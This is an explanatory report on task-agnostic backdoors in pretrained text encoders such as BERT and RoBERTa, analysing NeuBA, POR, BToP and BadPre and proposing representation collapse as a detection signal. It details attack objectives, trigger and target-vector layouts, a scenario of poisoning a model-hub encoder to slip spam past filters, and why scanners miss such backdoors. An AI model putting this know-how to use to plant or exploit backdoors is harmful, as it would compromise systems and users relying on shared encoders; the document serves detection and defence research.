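# Representation collapse as a sign of task-agnostic backdoors in pretrained text encoders

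## Pretrained text encoders and backdoors that name no task

A pretrained text encoder, such as the well-known BERT and RoBERTa, is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers called output vectors. A company or laboratory trains the encoder once on a very large body of text and publishes it, and other people adapt it to tasks such as filtering spam or sorting news by topic. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and can activate by putting a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, into the input. Some attackers plant the backdoor in the encoder itself, before anyone knows what task it will be used for. These task-agnostic backdoors make very different texts produce nearly the same output vector whenever the trigger is present. This loss of variation between texts is called representation collapse. Because it happens inside the encoder, a defender might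 hope to detect it there before the backdoor causes errors in a task.

### What an encoder outputs

An encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT), and puts a special token, [CLS], at the front. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers in which each position can draw on every other position, to its left and right, and the encoder outputs one vector per token. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model in two sizes, BERT-base with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and BERT-large with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector.

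The vectors a user needs depend on the task. To classify a whole text, say as a positive or negative review, users take the [CLS] vector as a summary of the text that follows it. To tag names, they use every token's vector to decide whether each word is part of a person's or a place's name. To fill in a missing word, they put another special token, [MASK], in the gap and predict the word from the vector at that position.

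The encoder learns through masked-word pretraining, which picks a share of the tokens at random (15% in BERT), replaces most of them with [MASK], and trains the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody had to label the 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia that BERT trained on.

BERT's designers pretrained the [CLS] vector to predict whether one passage follows another, but Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned. RoBERTa's developers dropped this task, as the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recounts. The vector that most classifiers depend on therefore gets much of its meaning only through fine-tuning, after the encoder is released. Anyone who inspects an encoder before fine-tuning cannot assume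 that a clean one gives different texts widely separated [CLS] vectors.

### Heads, fine-tuning and prompt-tuning

To adapt an encoder, the user puts a small classification layer on top of it, the head, and trains on labelled examples of the task; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, gives spam detection as an example. In BERT the head is a single table of weights *W*, with one row for each label. If *C* is the [CLS] vector of a text, the model's probabilities for the labels are

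softmax(*C Wᵀ*),

that is, one score per label, rescaled so that the scores are positive and add up to one. A spam filter on BERT-base has two labels, so its head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, on top of an encoder with 110 million. The formula has a consequence on which everything later depends: if two texts have the same *C*, they get the same probabilities and therefore the same label, whatever *W* the user has trained.

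Fine-tuning changes all the weights, in both the encoder and the head. It takes much less computation than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any result in their paper within an hour on a single Google AI processor.

Prompt-tuning leaves the encoder frozen and trains only a head and a soft prompt, a short sequence of extra vectors that enter the network alongside the text. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of trained parameters at about 0.01% of the number trained in fine-tuning for one common method, and between 0.1% and 3% for another. One frozen encoder can serve many tasks at once, each with its own soft prompt and head. Freezing doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. When Devlin and colleagues trained a separate network to tag names from BERT-base's frozen vectors, it came within 0.3 points of the fully fine-tuned model.

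Fine-tuning on enough clean data gradually removes a backdoor, and Wei and colleagues saw it fade as the training set grew. The backdoor persisted under prompt-tuning because the encoder's weights did not change. A company that freezes a backdoored encoder and reuses it can also expose every system it builds on that encoder.

### Backdoors with a label and without one

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines a backdoored language model as one that behaves as expected on clean inputs but produces an output of the attacker's choosing when the input contains the trigger. Testing on clean data therefore does not reveal the backdoor. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a backdoored BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it scored 93.2%, compared with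 93.6% for a clean BERT. The backdoored RoBERTa scored a tenth of a point higher than the clean one.

The usual measure of the attack itself is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the adapted model misclassifies as the attacker wants. For a label *c*, Zhang and colleagues compute

ASR*_c* = (triggered texts misclassified as *c*) / (texts that do not belong to *c*).

Published figures for attack success are not always comparable. Zhang and colleagues repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds and report the attack's best result for each label, which shows the worst case for a user rather than the typical one. Wei and colleagues insert each of the attacker's triggers in turn and count a success if any of them causes an error. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, count how many copies of a trigger a text needs before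 the model gets it wrong, instead of using a success rate.

The older kind of backdoor attack is task-specific. The attacker inserts the trigger into some training examples, changes their labels to a target label such as "not spam", and trains the model on these together with clean examples, so that it learns to associate the trigger with the target label. This works if the attacker controls the training for the task or can at least guess the task. An attack on BERT by Kurita and colleagues was built to survive fine-tuning, but it still needed a labelled dataset resembling the one the victim would use. In image recognition, Yao and colleagues tied the trigger to the internal representation of a target class instead of to the label, but the attack worked only if the victim's task included that class.

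An attacker who alters a bare encoder has no label to target, because the labels and the head that predicts them will come later, from the downstream user's dataset. The backdoor therefore has to act on the encoder's output vectors. Zhang and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2021 under the name NeuBA, and Shen and colleagues published another the same year, which later papers call POR. Both train the encoder to output a fixed target vector whenever the trigger appears. The attacker targets the [CLS] vector to attack text classifiers and the vectors of all tokens to attack name taggers.

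Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentiment classifier and the trigger "Don Quixote". A sentence expressing love for a Harry Potter book gets an ordinary-looking [CLS] vector and the label "positive". When "Don Quixote" replaces the book's title, the vector becomes a row of ones, which the head maps to "negative". No one chose that label in advance. The row of ones happens to lie on the negative side of the head's decision boundary.

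The attacker thus gives up control over which label a trigger produces. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT with different random seeds and found that a given trigger's label changed from seed to seed, while the success rate stayed close to 100% in most cases. To have a good chance of reaching the label they want, attackers plant several triggers with different target vectors, then query the victim's deployed system to see which label each trigger produces.

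### An altered encoder on a model hub

Attackers can distribute backdoored encoders through public model hubs. The largest is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload or download models. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a backdoored encoder there and advertises it as good for spam detection. A spam filter's operator downloads and adapts it. The attacker sends the filter test messages to find which trigger gives "not spam", then adds that trigger to real spam. Shen and colleagues uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face and reported it to the company, which confirmed the threat.

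An attacker can plant such a backdoor with little computation by briefly training a clean public encoder further, rather than pretraining one from scratch. Wei and colleagues altered a RoBERTa-base model in under 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and a RoBERTa-large in under 70.

Finding users is probably harder. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) counts more than two million public models on the site, about half of which have fewer than 200 downloads in total, so an unknown uploader's encoder will mostly go unused. Shen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could attract users with a model for a specialised field such as biomedicine, or with the newest architecture. Users have also got used to taking weights from strangers, which helps such an attacker. According to the Hugging Face report, developers with no institutional affiliation accounted for 17%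 of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, and many of them adapt and redistribute other people's models.

Text encoders are old technology by the standards of 2026, but people still download them in enormous numbers. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) attributes more than 45% of downloads to text encoders, including versions already fine-tuned for a task, and 9.5% to decoders, the text-generating models behind chatbots. BERT made up 64% of Google's downloads, and RoBERTa 48.3% of Meta's. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found a similar pattern in a July 2026 snapshot of the 3,000 models most downloaded over 30 days. Only one of the top ten was a text generator, and the others were mostly compact models for embedding, ranking and classifying text. Models that fill in masked words, the form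 in which BERT and RoBERTa first appear, had 7.1% of the downloads in that sample.

These download counts are decent evidence that many pipelines depend on the encoders, but poor evidence of how many decisions the encoders make. As Friedman explains, a "download" is a request for a model's files, and one automated system can make thousands of them without a person ever using the result. There are also technical reasons to expect encoders to remain in use. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), a comparison of encoders and decoders trained as matched pairs, found that masked-word training gives an advantage in classification and retrieval, and forecasts that encoders will keep outperforming other models of their size at these tasks.

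The defender may be someone who has just downloaded an encoder, or a hub operator who wants to screen uploads. Either one has all the weights, and can feed in any text, read any vector and compute gradients. Ordinary unlabelled sentences are easy to get, and Wei and colleagues' scanner needs only 2,000 of them. But the defender has no labels and does not know what the trigger is or whether there is one. A user may have a task in mind, but a hub operator does not, because thousands of people will download the same file for different purposes.

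### Why label-based scanners have nothing to scan

Most methods for finding backdoors in classifiers start from labels. For each label, Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to every input. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the scanner flags the model, because a planted trigger should be a shortcut to its target label. This search is harder for text because words are discrete, so an optimiser cannot gradually change one into another. Later text scanners, such as PICCOLO and DBS, instead optimise over how likely each word in the vocabulary is to belong to the trigger, but they still try to flip the model's predictions to a label.

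A bare encoder makes no such predictions. Its [CLS] output is a 768-dimensional vector, and no direction in that vector space counts as an error, so the search has no objective to optimise.

The defender could download a labelled dataset, train a head, and scan the resulting classifier. Wei and colleagues found that PICCOLO barely converged on task-agnostic backdoors when used this way. When they plotted the surface it searches, the region around the solution was much steeper and narrower for POR than for a backdoor tied to a label. They were promoting a rival method, so their account is not neutral, but the difficulty is plausible. The head's training has nothing to do with the attacker's target vector, so the label boundaries that guide the search may not be in useful places.

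Testing masked-word prediction probably won't reveal a backdoor that targets the [CLS] vector either, even though the task in effect makes the encoder a classifier with 30,000 labels, one per vocabulary entry. When Shen and colleagues train their backdoor, they keep the vectors of all the other tokens close to those of a clean encoder, even in texts that contain the trigger. The encoder should therefore predict masked words as usual while its [CLS] vector becomes entirely different.

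A defender can still look for the backdoor in the encoder's output vectors. Wei and colleagues planted a backdoor and inserted its trigger into 200 film-review sentences. The sentences' [CLS] vectors, which had been scattered, gathered at a single point. Seeing this collapse took no labels, but it did take the trigger, which a real defender does not have. Can a defender measure the collapse on generic text alone?

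## How an attacker ties a trigger to a fixed output vector

The point at which the triggered film reviews gathered was one that the attacker had picked before training. NeuBA and POR both work this way. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, added a third such attack, BToP, for users who adapt encoders with written prompts. (BadPre, another attack of the period, chooses no vector in advance.)

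### The two-part objective

Wei and colleagues describe all three attacks with a single formula. Let *f*(*x*; θ) be the output vector under attack for a text *x*, where θ stands for the encoder's weights. Let *x* ⊕ *t* be the same text with the trigger *t* inserted, and *v* the target vector for that trigger. The attacker looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · mean over triggered texts of *L*ₑ( *f*(*x* ⊕ *t*; θ), *v* ) + λ₂ · mean over clean texts of *L*ᵤ( *f*(*x*; θ) ).

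The first loss, *L*ₑ, measures how far the output for a triggered text lies from *v*. The second, *L*ᵤ, grows when the encoder stops behaving normally on clean text. λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two losses, and both losses need only unlabeled sentences.

The first loss alone has a useless solution, an encoder that outputs *v* for every input. Shen and colleagues point out that without a term for clean text, the clean outputs would also become the target vector, and anyone who tried to adapt the encoder would immediately see that it was broken. With both terms, the total loss can be small only if the encoder treats triggered and clean texts differently, so it has to learn to detect the trigger.

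The formula doesn't mention the distance between one text and another, yet collapse follows from it. Suppose that *n* triggered texts have the output vectors *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, with mean *z̄*. Then

(1/*n*) Σ ‖*zᵢ* − *v*‖² = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*zᵢ* − *z̄*‖² + ‖*z̄* − *v*‖².

A squared-error loss minimizes the left side. On the right, the first term is the spread of the texts' vectors around their mean, and the second is the distance from that mean to the target. Neither term can be negative, so training that brings the left side close to zero also brings the spread close to zero. The collapse is a by-product of training every text's vector toward the same target. The shift, meaning how far the trigger moves the vectors, depends on where the attacker put that target.

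### How NeuBA, POR and BToP fill in the formula

The three attacks differ in the vector they act on, in the distance they minimise and in how they keep clean behaviour intact.

| Attack | Vector under attack | Distance to the target | Clean behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA (2021) | [CLS] | mean squared error | masked-word training |
| POR (2021) | [CLS], or every token | mean squared error | frozen copy of the clean encoder |
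| BToP (2022) | [MASK] | straight-line (L2) distance | masked-word training |

The attacker chooses the output vector that they expect users to read. BToP attacks prompt-based fine-tuning, in which the user wraps each text in a template such as "It was a [MASK] movie" and trains the model to fill the gap with a word that stands for a label, like "good" or "bad". Unlike prompt-tuning, this changes the encoder's weights. But the model is still predicting masked words, as it did in pretraining, so Xu and colleagues expected fine-tuning to change the weights only a little and the [MASK] vector to stay near its target.

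Some models have no [CLS] token, so their users average the vectors of all tokens instead. Shen and colleagues adapted POR to that case with two triggers. After fine-tuning on Amazon product reviews, changing the label took an average of 1.29 copies of one trigger and 1.00 of the other. Because an attacker can't tell whether a user will read the averaged vector or [CLS], they also built a single encoder with one trigger for each. Both triggers still worked with fewer than two copies on average.

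The choice of distance matters less. The gradient of a squared error grows with the output's distance from the target, while the gradient of a plain L2 distance has the same size at any distance. Both losses reach their minimum only when the output equals *v*.

The way an attack protects clean behaviour affects how easily a defender can detect it. Masked-word training constrains the encoder's vectors only through its word predictions, so nothing in it acts directly on the [CLS] vector of a clean text. POR constrains the vectors more strictly. Shen and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the clean encoder, feed the same clean text to it and the encoder being trained, and penalise the squared difference between their outputs at every token, including [CLS]. This should keep the encoder's outputs on ordinary text almost the same as the original's. A defender who has the original and compares the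 two encoders on ordinary sentences will find little difference, unless one of those sentences happens to contain the trigger.

### Why one vector reaches every task

Let *g* be the head that some user later trains, for a task the attacker has never heard of. For a triggered text, the model's answer is

*g*( *f*(*x* ⊕ *t*) ) ≈ *g*(*v*),

and *x* has disappeared from the right-hand side. This extends to any head what the softmax formula implied for BERT's. The argument makes no assumption about the number of labels, their meaning or the data behind them, and *g* can be a single table of weights or a deep network.

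The "≈" needs some care, because training never brings the outputs exactly to *v*. Take a linear head with scores *Wz* + *b* for an output vector *z*, and suppose that label *i* beats label *j* at *v* by a margin *m*. If *z* lies within a distance ε of *v*, the gap between the two scores can change by at most ε‖*Wᵢ* − *Wⱼ*‖, where *Wᵢ* and *Wⱼ* are the rows of *W* for those labels. So *i* still wins as long as

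ε < *m* / ‖*Wᵢ* − *Wⱼ*‖.

The right-hand side is the distance from *v* to the boundary between the two labels. The farther *v* lies from this boundary, the less exact the collapse needs to be.

Wei and colleagues planted a POR backdoor in RoBERTa-base and found that the model's output vector for triggered text differed somewhat from the one they had designed, but had positive and negative entries in the same places. This sign pattern remained after prompt-tuning, whereas the signs for clean texts looked random.

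Shen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the vector from that of the trigger word. They paired each of three short triggers with each of three target vectors (all −1, all 1, and half of each), planted one pair per encoder, and fine-tuned and tested every encoder ten times. Changing the vector had a statistically significant effect on the number of trigger copies needed more often than changing the word did. The evidence is modest, because they used a significance level of 0.1 and made many comparisons, but it fits the geometry above, in which the position of *v* relative to the head's boundaries decides how well a trigger works.

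### Unknown labels and opposite vectors

The attacker can't know in advance which label a trigger will produce, because that label is *g*(*v*) and *g* does not exist until the user trains it. Planting several triggers helps only if *g* maps their target vectors to different labels.

Zhang and colleagues describe giving the triggers "contrastive values", most clearly a pair of opposite vectors, *v* and −*v*. Shen and colleagues reason that, because the head gives *v* the scores *Wv* + *b*, an attacker who wants to reverse the prediction would like a second vector with the scores −(*Wv* + *b*). The attacker can't change *W* or *b*, so the closest available guess is −*v*, which gets the scores −*Wv* + *b*.

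With two labels one can say precisely when the guess works. Subtract one label's score from the other's, and write *w* for the difference of the two rows of *W* and β for the difference of the two entries of *b*. The sign of *w*·*v* + β decides the label at *v*, and the sign of −*w*·*v* + β decides it at −*v*. The product of these two numbers is

β² − (*w*·*v*)²,

which is negative, so that the labels differ, exactly when |*w*·*v*| > |β|. A pair of opposite vectors therefore fails only if the head's built-in preference for one label outweighs everything it reads from the vector. The head that BERT's designers describe has no *b* at all, so for two labels the pair would always split, apart from the freak case of *w*·*v* = 0.

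The conclusion is weaker with more than two labels. If *b* is small, the label with the highest score at *v* has the lowest score at −*v*, so −*v* must produce a different label, but the attacker can't predict which one. Two orthogonal vectors are not guaranteed to produce different labels. In a two-label task with a head pointing in a random direction, they would fall on the same side of the boundary half the time.

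The six target vectors of BToP combine both ideas. Any two of them are either orthogonal or opposite, so they amount to three perpendicular axes with a target at each end. Shen and colleagues tested two larger layouts, both of which divide the output vector into blocks filled with 1 or −1:

- The first, POR-1, is a staircase. It starts at the vector of all −1 and flips one block at a time until it reaches all 1. With eight blocks this gives nine vectors.
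- POR-2 uses every combination of signs. With three blocks this gives eight vectors, which sit like the corners of a cube.

They planted each layout in BERT, fine-tuned on three multi-class datasets, and repeated the process ten times. For each dataset they recorded coverage, the share of labels that at least one trigger produced. For comparison, the last column below gives the average coverage if each of eight triggers were equally likely to land on any of the *k* labels, which is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)⁸.

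| Dataset | Labels | POR-1, nine triggers | POR-2, eight triggers | Eight random landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 67.8% | 61% |

POR-2 does clearly better than POR-1 on all three. Shen and colleagues take this as support for their guess that the regions of different labels are spread evenly through the output space, so that evenly spread vectors hit more of them. Comparison with chance suggests a more modest reading, in which POR-2 does about as well as chance or slightly better, and POR-1 does worse. This fits the geometry. Neighbouring steps of POR-1's staircase differ in one block out of eight, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.75 and they will often share a label. The staircase also contains only one opposite pair, while POR-2's cube has four.

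Adding triggers raises coverage more than either layout can. Using about twice as many triggers raised coverage on YouTube to 58% for POR-1 and 82% for POR-2. An attacker who wants one particular label out of nine will still sometimes fail to get it.

An attacker can learn the output vectors during training instead of designing them by hand. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *UOR* with contrastive learning, which pushes the outputs for different triggers apart and pulls the outputs for the same trigger together. They report that the learned vectors covered the output space more evenly than hand-made ones and gave better attack results on text classification.

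### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported success rates close to 100% for NeuBA on three tasks: film-review sentiment (the SST-2 dataset), offensive tweets (OLID) and spam email (Enron). They counted only the best trigger for each label.

Shen and colleagues found NeuBA much less effective when they compared it with POR later that year. They took the backdoored encoder that NeuBA's developers had released on Hugging Face, trained two more with NeuBA's method, and fine-tuned all three. They put a trigger at the start of each test text. The success rate, averaged over each model's six triggers, was 31% for the released encoder and 31% and 36% for the other two, compared with 78% for POR.

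The two sets of results can be reconciled because, in each of the three NeuBA models, one trigger had a success rate above 90% and most of the others did badly. Reporting only the best trigger therefore gives a much higher success rate than averaging across all of them. An attacker who can query the finished system can find the best trigger, so its success rate is the relevant one. Shen and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution. Their test also did not measure whether the weak triggers had collapsed the encoder's outputs before fine-tuning.

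Shen and colleagues prefer to count how many copies of a trigger an attack needs. They argue that a success rate for a fixed number of copies can mislead, because one copy may do nothing in a long document and many copies will nearly always work in a short one. They planted nine triggers in BERT, fine-tuned it on 8,000 examples and tested it on 1,000. On Amazon reviews the triggers needed 2.40 copies on average, with individual triggers ranging from 1.41 to 3.23. On a Twitter dataset of abusive messages the average was 1.88.

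A second experiment tested encoders that each carried a single trigger on nine datasets. The attack needed an average of 1.00 copies of the trigger on SST-2, whose texts are about 23 words long, and 1.53 on IMDB film reviews, which are about 300 words long. Text length explains only part of this difference, because Enron emails are only slightly longer than the IMDB reviews but needed 5.02 copies. The much longer messages in the Ling-Spam dataset needed 6.17. Spam filters, the standard example of a victim in this literature, were the hardest target among the nine datasets.

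In the same experiment, Shen and colleagues tested the earlier attack by Kurita and colleagues, which ties the trigger to a label, and trained it on labelled SST-2 data. On SST-2 itself, this attack needed one copy of the trigger, the same as POR. On the Twitter data, where the task is different, it needed 6.27 copies and POR needed 1.14, so the output vector carried over to the new task much better than the label did.

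The equation *f*(*x* ⊕ *t*) = *v* holds only when the text contains enough occurrences of the trigger. In one test, Shen and colleagues tied a target vector to the word "the". The encoder still supported a classifier with 94.2% accuracy on clean reviews, which contain many instances of "the". They found that a few occurrences in a normal text don't change the output, and that the target vector appears only when the count passes some threshold. A defender who inserts each candidate word only once could therefore miss a working trigger.

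POR also works on models other than BERT. Shen and colleagues planted two triggers in each of RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT, XLNet and BART, one tied to a vector of all −1s and the other to a vector of all 1s. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, the average number of trigger copies needed to cause a misclassification ranged from 1.00 to 3.13.

For name tagging, they trained BERT to output the target vector at every token of a triggered text. The fine-tuned tagger labelled 98.47% of names correctly on clean text, 0% with one trigger present and 0.05% with the other. When a trigger was present, it labelled most names as ordinary words. Accuracy over all words would have hidden this failure. It fell only from 99.71% to 73.13%, presumably because most words in a sentence are not names, so a tagger that labels every word as ordinary is usually right.

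In 2022 Xu and colleagues tested BToP on RoBERTa-large with six classification tasks, including the detection of fake reviews, fake news and hate speech. Each model learned from 16 labelled examples per class, or 64 for the two harder tasks, and each result is an average over four prompt templates. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on average and at least 98.1% of the time on every dataset. Success rates stayed about the same with up to 128 examples per class. The measure again favours the attacker, because an attack counts as successful if any one of the six triggers changes a correct prediction. With two labels and three pairs of opposite vectors, this should happen nearly always if the collapse survives fine-tuning at all.

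Xu and colleagues also searched a clean RoBERTa-large, using only plain text, for short phrases that spoil its masked-word predictions. Many of the phrases they found were leftover text from web pages, such as "Videos Loading Replay". Trying up to three such phrases of five tokens each changed 49.9% of correct predictions on average, well above what random words achieved. In most cases the phrases moved the [MASK] vector a long way, though less far than a planted trigger did, so a large shift on its own is weak evidence of a backdoor. Phrases chosen to move the [CLS] vector barely did so, and they did little better than random words against ordinary fine-tuned classifiers.

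NeuBA and POR are still the attacks people use to test defences. *Patronus* (2025), which proposes a way to find and remove such backdoors, uses both as baseline attacks in experiments on 15 pretrained models and nine tasks.

### Where the backdoor sits in the network

An encoder first uses a table to turn each token into a vector, its embedding, then passes these vectors through its layers. Kurita and colleagues had replaced the embeddings of their trigger words, which leaves a visible change in the table. To test whether POR also relies on the table, Shen and colleagues swapped parts between a backdoored BERT and a clean one.

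They ran 200 clean and 200 triggered texts through the hybrids and compared outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On triggered texts, the outputs of a model with the clean embedding table and the backdoored layers had a similarity of 1.00 to those of the backdoored BERT and 0.00 to those of the clean one. With the backdoored table and the clean layers, the similarities were −0.02 and 0.97. The backdoor is therefore in the layers, and inspecting only the embeddings won't reveal it. On clean texts, every similarity was 0.97 or higher, as one would expect from training against a frozen copy.

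They then looked at attention scores, which set how much each position in a layer draws on the others. For the sentence "I love the movie" with a trigger that the tokenizer splits into two fragments, they added up the scores from all the attention heads in each layer. The [CLS] position gave the trigger very little weight in the clean BERT, but in the backdoored one it gave high weight to the trigger's first fragment from the seventh layer to the twelfth.

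The second fragment got almost no attention weight from [CLS], but inserting the first fragment alone never produced the target vector, however many times Shen and colleagues repeated it. In the first three layers of the backdoored model, the first fragment attended to the second. This suggests that the early layers recognise the whole trigger and the later ones pass the result to [CLS]. The result for a trigger of four fragments was consistent with this. In the second-to-last layer of the backdoored model, the vectors of the four fragments were very similar to one another and closer to the [CLS] vector than those of the other words. The clean model did not show this pattern.

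If [CLS] takes most of its information from the trigger, the rest of the text can have little influence on the output, which would explain why different texts end up at the same point. It might also explain why long texts need more copies of the trigger, since the attention scores from one position always add up to one and each extra word takes a share. The attention evidence is weaker than the evidence from the exchange of parts, though. Shen and colleagues show the scores in detail for one sentence and give similar examples. Because they observed the scores without altering them, the high weight on the trigger could be a cause of the collapse or merely accompany some other change in the layers.

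## Attacks that choose no vector in advance

NeuBA, POR and BToP all begin with a target vector that the attacker designs. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2022), which reviews often list beside them, sets no target for any output vector. Instead, it corrupts the encoder's masked-word training so that a trigger makes the encoder guess masked words badly. Cheng and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that it uses "the same strategy" as POR. A scanner that looks for collapse would catch such an encoder only if the bad guesses also bring the vectors of different texts together.

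### Wrong answers in masked-word training

For each training text from Wikipedia, Chen, Meng and colleagues made a second copy with a trigger at a random position. The trigger was one of five rare strings, such as "cf" or "mn". In the copy they also replaced the correct answers for the masked words with wrong ones. They then trained BERT-base further on both sets, minimising

Σ over clean texts of *L*(correct answers) + α · Σ over triggered texts of *L*(wrong answers).

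Here *L* is the usual cross-entropy loss of masked-word training, which is low when the model gives the listed answer a high probability. The weight α was 1.

BadPre tries two ways of choosing the wrong answer for a masked word. If the text is "The film was [MASK]" and the correct answer is "good", the first strategy puts in a random word, which might be "harbour", and the second puts in an antonym, "bad". Neither strategy aims at a label in a downstream task. Du and colleagues describe BadPre's main purpose as disrupting the encoder's normal performance.

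### What random answers imply

Let *q*(*w*) be the probability that the attacker randomly draws the word *w*. Chen, Meng and colleagues describe the word once as drawn from the training text and once as drawn from the vocabulary. The first would favour common words and the second would make all words equally likely, but in both cases *q* does not depend on the sentence.

Now let *pₓ*(*w*) be the probability that the model gives to *w* at a masked position in a triggered text *x*. Its average loss there is

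−Σ*_w* *q*(*w*) log *pₓ*(*w*) = H(*q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *pₓ*).

H(*q*) is the entropy of the draw, which training can't change. KL(*q* ‖ *pₓ*) measures how far the model's distribution is from *q* and is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when *pₓ* = *q* for every triggered text, so the best the encoder can do is predict the same distribution regardless of the sentence.

This constrains the vectors too. BERT's final word layer computes the probabilities as softmax(*Eh* + *b*), where *h* is the vector that enters the layer and *E* has one row *e_w* for each of the 30,000 words. Two vectors *h* and *h*′ give the same probabilities exactly when

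*E*(*h* − *h*′) = *c* · (1, 1, …, 1)

for some number *c*, because softmax ignores a constant added to every score. If only *h* = *h*′ satisfies this, the layer is injective up to such a constant, and every triggered text must have the same *h*. The assumption is reasonable. A nonzero difference between the vectors has 768 numbers to work with, and it would have to change 30,000 scores by exactly the same amount.

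In practice training stops short of the minimum, so *h* will be only nearly constant. If the *h* of some text misses the ideal point by a small δ, its loss rises by about

½ · Var( *e_w* · δ ), with *w* drawn from *q*.

The penalty is large when δ changes the scores of different words by different amounts, and close to zero when it hardly affects them. So the collapse should be tight in directions that affect word predictions and could be loose in others.

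BERT also applies a small transformation to the encoder's output vector to get *h*. That transformation can map different output vectors to the same *h*, so even a constant *h* would not prove that the encoder's outputs at the masked positions are identical.

### What antonyms imply

The distribution that minimises the loss is the clean prediction with each word swapped for its antonym, so it differs from text to text. For "The film was [MASK]" the model should learn to favour words like "bad" and "boring", and for "The soup was [MASK]" words like "cold". To produce these predictions, the encoder must still use the content of the sentence, so the derivation predicts no collapse here.

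It may not even predict much of a shift. Chen, Meng and colleagues suggest that a word and its antonym usually fit the same contexts. If they are right, a clean encoder already gives "bad" a fair probability wherever "good" fits, so learning to swap the two words requires only small changes.

Random words worked far better than antonyms in their attacks. An encoder they trained with antonyms scored 92.3% on film-review sentiment (SST-2), slightly above the clean model. Across eight tasks, its largest loss of accuracy was about 4%, on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. With random words, accuracy on the same task fell by 61%.

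### The step from masked words to [CLS]

Everything above concerns masked positions, but a user who builds a classifier discards the word layer and reads the [CLS] vector. BadPre's loss has no term for that vector, and Chen, Meng and colleagues also left out the next-sentence task that had trained it in the original BERT. Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), who propose the defence *Obliviate* for encoders with frozen weights, note that [CLS] isn't BadPre's direct focus. Any collapse of [CLS] would therefore be a side effect.

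A trigger may also make [CLS] vectors collapse, because all positions pass through the same layers, and weights that replace the content of a masked position with something generic when a trigger is present could do the same to [CLS]. But the collapse may be incomplete. Chen, Meng and colleagues compared attention weights in a clean and a backdoored encoder on one triggered film review. The weights were very similar in the first ten layers, and the backdoored encoder paid more attention to the trigger only in the last two. By then [CLS] has already gathered information about the sentence, and no part of the loss trains the encoder to erase it.

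No paper seems to have measured how close together the [CLS] vectors of different texts lie when a BadPre trigger is present. In the closest related work, Kim and colleagues compare the outputs of adapted models with the output of the backdoored encoder, which shows how much of the attack survives adaptation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, tested six backdoors that are tied to a label, and their detection method scores how far a text's [CLS] vector lies from those of clean texts. That distance can be large even when the vectors of triggered texts remain spread out.

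The missing experiment would be cheap, since the triggers are public: insert "cf" into a few hundred sentences and compare their [CLS] vectors.

### What BadPre's task results suggest

The downstream results give some indirect evidence. Chen, Meng and colleagues took the encoder trained with random words and fine-tuned it on ten tasks. Without a trigger, most results were within 1% of a clean BERT's, but question answering was about 4% worse and the small inference dataset RTE was 7.7% worse. With a trigger, results on all ten tasks were much worse.

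If the triggered [CLS] vectors had collapsed completely, the head would give every text the same label, and accuracy would equal that label's share of the data. The last column below gives those shares, calculated from the public validation sets, and the other columns give accuracy on triggered inputs. When an input has two sentences, the trigger is in the first.

| Task | Clean BERT | BadPre | One label for everything |
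|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.2% | 51.3% | 49.1% or 50.9% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% or 50.5% |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 66.4% | 47.3% | 47.3% or 52.7% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 81.4% | 31.6% | 31.6% or 68.4% |
| MNLI (inference, three labels) | 83.9% | 33.0% | 31.8%, 32.7% or 35.4% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 86.6% | 54.3% | 36.8% or 63.2% |

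The scores on QNLI, RTE and MRPC match, to the decimal place, those from always predicting a single label, and the scores on SST-2 and MNLI come close. On MRPC the F1 score for paraphrases was also exactly zero, so the model found none of them. The score on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, is a correlation between predictions and labels. It fell to zero, which is also consistent with a single label, since a fixed label scores zero by convention. Random guessing also gets zero, although Chen, Meng and colleagues call the result worse than random guessing.

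A fixed label also explains why accuracy falls only to about 50% on SST-2, QNLI and RTE, where the two labels are about equally common. Chen, Meng and colleagues wanted every triggered input to get a wrong answer, which would mean 0% accuracy, but a model that always answers "negative" is still right about every negative review.

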